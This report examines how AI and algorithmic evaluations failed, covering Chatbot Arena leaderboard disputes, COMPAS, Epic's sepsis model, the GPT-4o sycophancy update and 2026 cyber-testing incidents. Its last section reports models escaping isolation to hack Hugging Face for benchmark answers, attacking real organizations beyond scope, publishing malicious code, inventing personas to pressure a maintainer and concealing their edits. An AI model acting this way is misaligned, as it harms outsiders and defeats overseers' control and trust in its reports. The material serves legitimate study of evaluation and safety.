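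When luck in private testing inflates a model's score, the inflation shrinks as new people vote. If a model starts with 3,000 votes from private testing and then receives 3,000 new ones, the expected inflation falls by half. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the inflation disappears at once if the public score uses only votes cast after release. In early 2025, however, the Arena counted votes from private testing and could announce a score once a model had 2,000 votes in total. The inflation was therefore greatest at launch, when companies advertise their scores. An extra 11 points would have lifted the fourth-placed model to first on the August 2026 leaderboard, even though 11 points change the chance of winning a vote by less than two percentage points.

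A real advantage does not fade, and the Arena's team regards it as a benefit because "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". The critics doubt that the best model on the Arena is also the best for other purposes. Voters may prefer a variant for its style, and a company that selects for their votes will get more of that style. Meta could not fully rely on the Arena's defence, because the variant that won so many votes was not the model the company released.

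Three kinds of data would show how much of the gain was real:

- The score and number of votes for every variant, including those the company dropped, would show how large the differences were before selection.
- The winner's score from votes cast after its release would show whether its lead lasted. If the lead came from luck, the score should fall back toward the average of the other variants.
- The variants' results on tests unrelated to the Arena would show whether the winner was better at anything besides attracting votes.

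The Arena already has the data for the first of these, and for the second whenever a company releases the variant it tested. Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every private score. Willison wanted a note beside each leading model stating how many variants the company had tested and how they scored.

### Data shares, removals and training

Each battle also gives companies data, because their models receive the user's prompt. Singh and colleagues used the models' shares of all battles to estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. LMArena disputed a claim that open-source models made up only 8.8%, saying that open models accounted for 40.9% once Llama and Google's Gemma were included. The paper lists fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%.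 Together with the open-weight models, they account for 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure. The dispute over this number was therefore mostly about definitions, and it doesn't affect the estimate that OpenAI and Google together received roughly 40% of the data.

Part of the imbalance came from how often the Arena showed each model. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, while the highest rate for the startup Reka was 3.3%. The operators said they showed the best models more often to improve the experience for users. They also adjust scores for unequal sampling, so a model does not gain points just by appearing more often. However, appearing more often does make its score more precise and gives its maker more prompts.

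Singh and colleagues also found that the Arena had nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected about 88% of open-weight models, 89% of fully open-source models and 80% of proprietary ones. The researchers warned that such removals could distort the scores because the questions change over time. English fell from over 80% of prompts to nearly 50% in less than two years, and a model removed early would keep a score based on the old mix. In a demonstration with four invented models, the ranking changed when one was removed halfway through a shift from one type of task to another. This shows that removals can alter a ranking, but it does not measure how many real models the Arena ranked wrongly. LMArena did not dispute the removals and promised to mark retired models clearly.

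To find out whether Arena data helps a company improve its score, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different amounts of it. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. For each prompt, GPT-4o chose between the copy's answer and one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

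| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the "112%" gain in the paper's abstract. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is not the Arena, because its questions are fixed and an AI model judges the answers. Singh and colleagues had defended using ArenaHard in its place by citing a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) later found a weaker match. Its AI-judged rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.43 to 0.54 with the Arena's, depending on the model used for comparison, which means that they agreed on the order of about 71% to 77% of model pairs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also found that uncorrected AI verdicts can produce a different ranking from human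 votes.

Even a perfect match between the rankings would not show how many Arena points a model gains from this kind of training. The operators are therefore right that nobody has demonstrated a 112% gain on the Arena. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that training on Arena data helps a model answer Arena-style questions without improving its general knowledge. Recent data may be especially useful, because 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received from the Arena in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. The operators did not deny that data could help, and according to The Decoder, they called it "a positive thing" if testing and data helped companies fit their models to people's preferences.

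### What each side conceded

The researchers replaced their simulation and added the confidence intervals that the Arena had accused them of omitting. *The Leaderboard Illusion* was accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The accepted version's abstract no longer mentions Meta, Google or OpenAI, but it still includes the 27 variants, the data shares and the 112% gain on ArenaHard.

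404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reported that the Arena accepted some criticisms and disputed several of the numbers. The table compares the researchers' five demands with the policy Arena (2026) updated on April 30.

| Demand | Policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted: the company receives its private results and may withdraw a model |
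| Limit the number of private variants per company | No fixed limit: every company may test several if the platform has room |
| Remove equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Usually equal chances, with more battles for new and leading models |
| List all removed models | Adopted: a public list since June 2025 |

The Arena also made changes that were not among the five demands. In its reply to the paper, it promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The rule in place by September (LMArena, 2025) covers every model that a company has tested anonymously, but it requires only "enough" fresh votes. The 2026 policy also addresses what happened with Llama 4. A company that wants a score shortly before a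 model's public release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released model differs, the Arena removes it until it can be tested again.

LMArena seems to have scaled back its commitment to sharing data. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy* from mid-2025 promised to share all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 1, so that anyone could reproduce it. By September the policy offered only "a fraction" of the platform's data, and the 2026 version has the same wording.

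The central dispute, over how much private testing inflated scores, remains open. The Arena reduced the scope for future inflation, but the private scores that would show how much past results were inflated are still unpublished. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) treats the distortions as documented, while Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, note that their extent "is debated".

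### The Arena in late 2026

The Arena kept growing after the controversy. By August 2026, its text leaderboard covered 394 models and drew on more than 7.9 million votes. The company raised $150 million in January at a valuation of $1.7 billion and another $200 million in October at $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. Arena reports tens of millions of visitors a month and has added a preliminary alignment ranking, which covers behaviour such as unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a task. Investors and visitors may value the service for reasons other than the accuracy of its rankings, so interviews are a better guide to whether researchers still rely on it.

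The Arena now has a commercial interest. LMArena (2026) announced in January that it earned its revenue by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and that it worked with OpenAI, Google and xAI, all of which it also ranks. This gives outsiders another reason to want the full voting data, though it does not show that the Arena favours its customers.

Some critics object to the voters themselves. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Surge AI argues that voters reward length, formatting and confidence over accuracy. The cake pan vote was clearly wrong, but Surge AI's evaluations compete with the Arena's, and one company's judgement of 500 votes is weak evidence about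 millions of others.

Hays and colleagues found that companies can benefit from luck even without private testing. A company that publicly enters several copies of a model gets several chances at a high score. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead of one, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. In simulations based on the Arena's scores from January 2026, adding a single copy moved some models up seven or more places.

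They propose that each company rank its own models before the votes come in. No model could then receive a higher score than one its maker had ranked above it. A company that entered two identical copies would have to rank them in advance, and could no longer wait to see which scored higher by chance. The method doesn't require the Arena to detect copies, which would be difficult when companies keep their models secret.

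In November 2026, Fleisig and colleagues used about 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models to study deliberate manipulation of the leaderboard. Someone who wants to promote a model can vote for it, or vote against its rivals when they face weaker opponents. Both require knowing which models are answering, and the researchers could identify open-weight models from their answers with more than 80% precision. Other methods are to ask questions in a language the favoured model handles unusually well, or to enter copies of models that it beats but its rivals don't. Each method could raise some models by 15 to 20 places, and a combination could raise a model by up to 45.

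These results come from simulations on stored votes, so the attacks did not have to get past the Arena's defences against bots and suspicious voting. The largest gains required up to 10,000 manipulated votes, about a tenth of the dataset. The same share of the August 2026 text leaderboard would be about 790,000 votes. But many models could gain two or three places with less than 2% of the votes. Models already in second to fourth place were harder to move.

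## Systems that passed their tests and failed in use

Chatbot Arena's critics had to infer from votes and scores what companies had done in private. Once a system that tested well is in everyday use, critics can compare its outputs with what happened to the people it affected. Two early disputes of this kind were over a score for predicting crime and an alarm for hospital patients, and researchers have since had time to work out why the two sides disagreed. A more recent case began in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it.

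### COMPAS and the choice between two kinds of fairness

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. By 2016, American officials were using or considering such scores for decisions about bail, parole and, in some states, sentencing.

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of people in Broward County, Florida, with records of who reoffended within two years. It counted any score above 4 as high risk. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Among people who did reoffend, it rated black defendants low risk about half as often as white ones. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against black defendants.

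Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group reoffended. Statisticians call this property predictive parity. ProPublica had checked a different property, error rate balance, which requires both groups to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, re-analysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 people and found that both sides had their facts right. COMPAS satisfied predictive parity and failed error rate balance. Chouldechova also proved that this was unavoidable. The proof uses four quantities:

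- p, the base rate, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders rated low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives:

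FP = pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only the factor p/(1 − p) differs between them, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. The table shows the calculation for two invented groups of 1,000 people, both with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35.

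| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 (50%) | 400 (40%) |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 325 | 260 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 217 | 173 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The recorded base rates in Broward County were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. Some of ProPublica's critics said its cutoff of 4 was too low and 7 would be more suitable, but the imbalance persisted at 7. Changing the cutoff can't remove the imbalance as long as the score satisfies predictive parity, the base rates differ and the predictions are imperfect.

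Northpointe could have equalized the error rates only by giving up the property it was defending. If both invented groups had a false positive rate of 36% and a false negative rate of 35%, about 64% of the people rated high risk in group A would reoffend, compared with 55% in group B. Defendants in group B could then complain that the rating exaggerated their risk.

After the proof, people had to choose a fairness criterion rather than ask which side had measured fairness correctly. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The choice depends partly on what officials do with the score. If a high-risk rating adds a year to a sentence, non-reoffenders in group A will serve on average more than seven weeks longer than non-reoffenders in group B, which is a strong reason to care about false positives. If the rating gives people access to help, as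 some risk scores are meant to do, a false negative may be the more serious error.

Critics can also dispute the base rates, because records of reoffending depend partly on whom the police arrest, and the proof does not establish that those records are accurate.

### The Epic sepsis model

The next dispute was about accuracy. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis so the software can alert staff. Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

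Epic's documents reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUC here is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a patient who doesn't. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan.

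The University of Michigan's hospital had chosen an alert threshold within the range Epic suggested. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that, at that threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. Sepsis occurred in 7% of hospitalizations. In 1,000 typical hospitalizations, the model would catch about 22 cases, miss 44 and raise about 159 false alarms. Of the patients without an alert, 95% did not have sepsis, only slightly more than the 93% of all patients who did not have it.

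Epic objected that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. If tuning means moving the alert threshold, skipping it can't explain the low AUC, which takes every possible threshold into account. Retraining the model on a hospital's own patients could have raised the AUC, and Epic later made this possible.

A larger disagreement was over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that a study author said Epic "isn't wrong" in its own analysis, but considered a definition based on billing codes too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. Billing codes record that a patient had sepsis at some point during a stay, so a test that relies on them can count a prediction as correct even if the model's score rose only after doctors had begun treatment.

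The model's inputs included antibiotics, which made this more likely. Doctors usually order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so part of the score may have reflected that suspicion. Such a model can do well on accuracy tests and still give doctors little warning. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the use of antibiotics as an input, the definition of sepsis and differences between hospitals among the likely reasons that Epic's results differed from those of outsiders.

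*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside studies of Epic's original sepsis model found AUCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Epic's figures were therefore achievable at some hospitals, but a buyer could not assume they would hold elsewhere.

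Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It learns from each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The 2026 study compared both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. For each version and site, the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of cases.

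| | Version 1, Michigan (2021 study) | Version 1, four systems (2026 study) | Version 2, four systems (2026 study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Sepsis cases caught | 33% | 60% | 60% |
| Alerts that were correct | 12% | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, and this time the outside results support its claims. Two features of the study may have made the model look better than it is. Following Epic's instructions, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, which excluded up to 30% of sepsis cases at one site. Doctors also saw the new version's alerts, which can prompt the tests and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. However, sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

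The better AUC also doesn't mean that a typical alert is reliable. Staff must look into 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours. The AUC is lower when researchers judge every score the model produces instead of counting each hospital stay once. At Michigan it drops from 0.82 to 0.75 for sepsis within four hours, so two honest reports on the same model can differ considerably.

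Epic told the researchers that 95 health care organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version in August 2025. More than 100 organizations were still using the first version four years after the critical study.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Epic and its critics were at least trying to measure the same thing, whereas none of the tests OpenAI required for release measured the behaviour that went wrong. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to please the user. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

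OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, which the software developer Simon Willison criticized as "relatively thin". On May 2 it published a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which Willison compared to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

According to the longer post, OpenAI tested the update in several ways. Results on fixed test sets for mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness "generally looked good". In an A/B test, the small number of users given the new version seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, preferences and usage. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but had not yet made this work part of the release process.

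The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before release. Some of them said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a few subjective impressions justified holding back an update with good results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

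### Why approval ratings could not catch flattery

People often like flattery, so a test that counts approval can score a flattering model higher than a candid one. Suppose 100 users each show the model a plan, and 20 of the plans are bad. A candid model wins approval from 90% of the users with good plans and 40% of those with bad ones, or 80% overall. A model that praises every plan wins approval from 90% of all users. An A/B test would show a ten-point improvement, all of it from users the model had misled, and a larger test would only measure that improvement more precisely.

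Training had made the problem worse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the model learned partly from the kind of feedback that OpenAI then used to judge it, a clear example of Goodhart's law. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

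Users also rate an answer within seconds, but may not find out for weeks that the advice was bad. OpenAI admitted in its short post that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few people in distress also hardly affect the average rating of a large group.

The A/B test probably measured what users liked accurately, but OpenAI mistakenly treated their approval as evidence that the model was good for them. The company published no scores from any of these tests, so outsiders can't tell how favourable the results were or how strongly the testers objected.

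### What OpenAI changed, and how developers test for sycophancy in 2026

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It said that problems of behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, could now block a release even if the A/B results were good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let volunteers try some updates early and announce small changes it would previously have left unexplained. The rule about testers' impressions deals most directly with what went wrong in April, but outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI follows it.

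Sycophancy affected more than one update and more than one company. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. Techzine reported that Anthropic's Claude models were more cautious than several of OpenAI's about helping with misuse, but that they too were regularly sycophantic and sometimes confirmed users' delusions. OpenAI's *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* added that GPT-5, released after the tests, was substantially less sycophantic. Both companies cautioned that the scenarios were artificial.

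A simple test for sycophancy is to show a model the same weak essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the verdicts. The essay's quality is the same both times, so the test needs no approval rating. Fixed tests of this kind remain one of OpenAI's main methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, says these tests check, among other things, whether models follow the Model Spec, the company's written standard for their behaviour, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

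A fixed test covers only problems that someone has thought of, and a model may recognize it as a test. OpenAI studied models that often reasoned about what an evaluation was looking for. Surprisingly, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the scores remained useful for comparing models even though they were inaccurate estimates of how often each would misbehave.

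OpenAI also replays real conversations, with identifying details removed, and has a new model continue them. Replays can include vanity, anger or distress that test writers might not think to invent. But the original user can't react to the new reply, so a replay can't show how flattery would have changed the rest of the conversation. To find rarer failures, OpenAI has AI agents repeatedly change the situation and observe how the model responds. When the agents find a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI checks it and writes a new test.

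### Single messages and long conversations

The harm from flattery can build up over many messages, so it matters how many messages a test covers. On August 26, 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had used ChatGPT for months and died by suicide that April. Much of the later argument over testing is about whether OpenAI should have relied on single-message tests.

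The family's claims are allegations, not findings by a court.

 

PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's ChatGPT-assisted death* reports that the parents cite GPT-4o's self-harm test scores from the system card, or safety report, that OpenAI published with GPT-5. The model scored 100% with single prompts and 73.5% with longer dialogues. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the parents call this a "critical defect" that became apparent only when the system card was published. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software rated the self-harm risk of an image from their son Adam's last day at 0%, despite months of earlier messages about self-harm. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI deliberately cut short its safety testing to release GPT-4o sooner.

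OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) describes a court filing in which the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. That count does not address the criticism of the tests, because a model can give the right reply 100 times and a dangerous one later. Counting good replies assesses each message separately, just as a single-prompt test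 does.

Rare errors adding up over a conversation could explain the scores of 100% and 73.5%. If a model handles each message properly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 74% chance of getting through 30 messages without an error (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74), and more than a one-in-three chance of a perfect score on 100 single prompts. OpenAI gives a different explanation, that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. Evaluators could test this by measuring whether the error rate rises with a message's position in the conversation, which would point to weakening safeguards, or stays flat, which would point to accumulation.

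A later suit shows that a company's candour about a failed test can be used against it. In a passage about how GPT-4o treated Lines, the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the model had skewed toward "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses. OpenAI's post made that admission about the April 2025 update, and the post-mortem does not settle whether GPT-4o had the same fault at other times.

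In November 2026, Anthropic addressed test length in *Building strong safety evaluations*, as part of wider advice on designing and reporting evaluations. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports the company's warning that people often draw out harmful information in small steps, so a good first answer does not guarantee good later ones. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a partner. Each question looks harmless, but together they show an intention to target vulnerable people.

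Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's replies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. This rule suits self-harm conversations, where one bad reply can matter more than many good ones, but it makes scores depend on conversation length. If errors are independent, a model that passes 74% of 30-message conversations would pass about 90% of 10-message ones, so developers can compare scores only if their test conversations are of similar length.

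Longer tests still need a definition of a good reply, and Anthropic's advice on this conflicts with part of the Raines' case. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI weakened its protections in May 2024, when it stopped instructing its model to refuse to discuss self-harm and instead told it to stay in the conversation. Anthropic argues that declining to engage with a user in crisis is a failure, and that a model could do well on a test of refusals while giving no support. As with COMPAS, people have to choose a criterion before they can judge whether the system passed. Anthropic suggests counting both harmful help and needless refusals, which at least prevents a developer from improving one by ignoring the other.

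Single-message tests also make it hard to tell good models apart. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of users* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single requests involving clear risk, compared with 97.2% for its predecessor, Opus 4.1. The company reports results for longer conversations separately.

OpenAI has since changed the product as well as the tests. It now sends some sensitive conversations to safer models and reminds users to take breaks during long sessions, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. In May 2026 OpenAI described short safety summaries that carry earlier warning signs into later conversations. In its own tests, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI again asked which responses users preferred, but this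 time only to check that the summaries had not made ordinary chats worse, which approval ratings can measure.

Realistic conversations are expensive to write and grade, so evaluators tend to use fewer. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* suggests at least 1,000 items for a simple single-message test but only 100 for a complex test of longer conversations. With 100 conversations and a pass rate of 73.5%, the standard error is about 4.4 percentage points, so an evaluator could easily miss a real improvement of five points. Anthropic also warns that simulated users may not behave like real ones, and asks evaluators to check them against real use where possible.

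## Incident investigations: the AI cyber-testing incidents of 2026

Simulations cause a different problem in tests of hacking ability, where a model that reaches the real internet may treat what it finds there as part of the exercise. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI models had acted against real people or organizations during such tests, which are a type of capability evaluation. The incidents also revealed that Anthropic's alignment evaluations had not shown the company how far one of its models would go to complete a task.

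### Four disclosures in seven weeks

Hacking tests are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Testers usually switch off the filters that block hacking in public products, to measure everything the model can do. That leaves the test environment and the model's own training to protect outsiders.

| Disclosed | Tester | How the models reached outside systems | Extent |
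|---|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI | They broke out of a sealed environment | Systems of the company Hugging Face |
| July 30 | Anthropic | A mistake left the internet open | Three organizations, in six runs |
| August 4 | AISI | AISI allowed internet access | 19 actions, in 10 of 122 runs |
| September 9 | Anthropic | A mistake left the internet open | Third-party systems, in one run |

Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI's model had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the solutions to ExploitGym, the benchmark it was taking. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, spent six days at OpenAI and published a fuller account on August 26. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized board, and 700 of them took part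 in the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that their aim was to find out how ExploitGym's scorer worked. It also estimated that the attack the benchmark intended was impossible on 30% to 40% of its target programs, so many agents could not succeed without cheating. METR could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it, and 7% of the transcripts METR examined were fake.

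OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases, all in environments built by an outside company, Irregular. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer data.
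- Claude Mythos 5, a model that only selected cybersecurity partners can use, published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target, broke into an unrelated company's application, and stopped when it recognized that the company was real.

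AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* noted that the companies' own incidents had involved no obvious attempt to con people.

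Anthropic's fourth case happened in January 2026, but the company's first search missed it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it from stopping. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also took control of a third party's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

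Meta had a similar incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that an outside tester's mistake gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access in July, and that the model altered a real website's database.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

On July 30, Anthropic described its three cases as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had instructed the models to attack a target and wrongly assured them that nothing they could reach was real. Practice networks often include realistic details, so a convincing website did not prove that the models were on the live internet. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself. It conceded that Mythos 5 had gone to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour.

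Anthropic's first response to the AISI incident also stressed the test conditions. It said AISI had tested the models under "deliberately permissive conditions" (quoted in Liu and Gold, *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, 2026). By the end of August, Anthropic attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

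The September assessment describes biased reasoning as interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and recklessness as continuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic now rated the Mythos 5 case as the most worrying, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

The July account had relied heavily on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. In its chain of thought, Mythos 5 repeatedly called the internet a simulation. There was already reason to doubt such statements, because models in AISI's earlier tests of cheating often failed to admit what they had done.

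### What the altered replays showed

An incident transcript records the combined effect of the model, the instructions and the faulty environment. To separate their effects, Anthropic's researchers changed one detail at a chosen point in saved transcripts and ran the model from there many times. The table gives their main results for Mythos 5.

| Change to the transcript | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
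| Added signs that the internet was real, just before it committed to its plan | Said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but acted outside the test environment in about 45% either way |
| Added a plain statement that the system was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
| Added a reminder of what was in scope, immediately before its next action | Stopped in 90% of replays |
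| Added the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of replays |

The first result is hard to reconcile with the July account. If a mistaken belief had caused the harm, evidence that made the model doubt the belief should have made it more cautious. The plain statement did stop the original attack, so the model responded to the facts, but it needed far more certainty than a careful person would. The results with reminders suggest that the model's own recent activity also mattered, because a few turns of it were enough to weaken a clear instruction.

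Anthropic also took the responses that Mythos 5 had received from outside systems and showed them to fresh copies of the model, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic takes this gap as a sign of bias. But the copies had not read the false statement that there was no internet access, so some of the gap could come from that statement rather than from bias.

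In another experiment, the researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. It also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read (27%, compared with 13%). When it admitted some risk and they asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. These answers contradict one another, so they can't all be honest reports of what the model believed. But small changes in wording also changed the answers, so any single percentage is unreliable.

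The interpretability evidence is weaker. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 had called its environment simulated, the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. But the tool's descriptions can include made-up details, and some descriptions of "rationalizing" may only reflect that the model was writing an argument. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own.

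Replays also undermined the most hopeful part of the July account, that the research model had stopped its attack. When the researchers reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.43). If the chances are not independent, it might never stop, and Anthropic does not know whether they are. When the instructions offered a legitimate way to end the task, the same model always gave up soon after losing its target, so a better-designed test would probably have prevented this incident.

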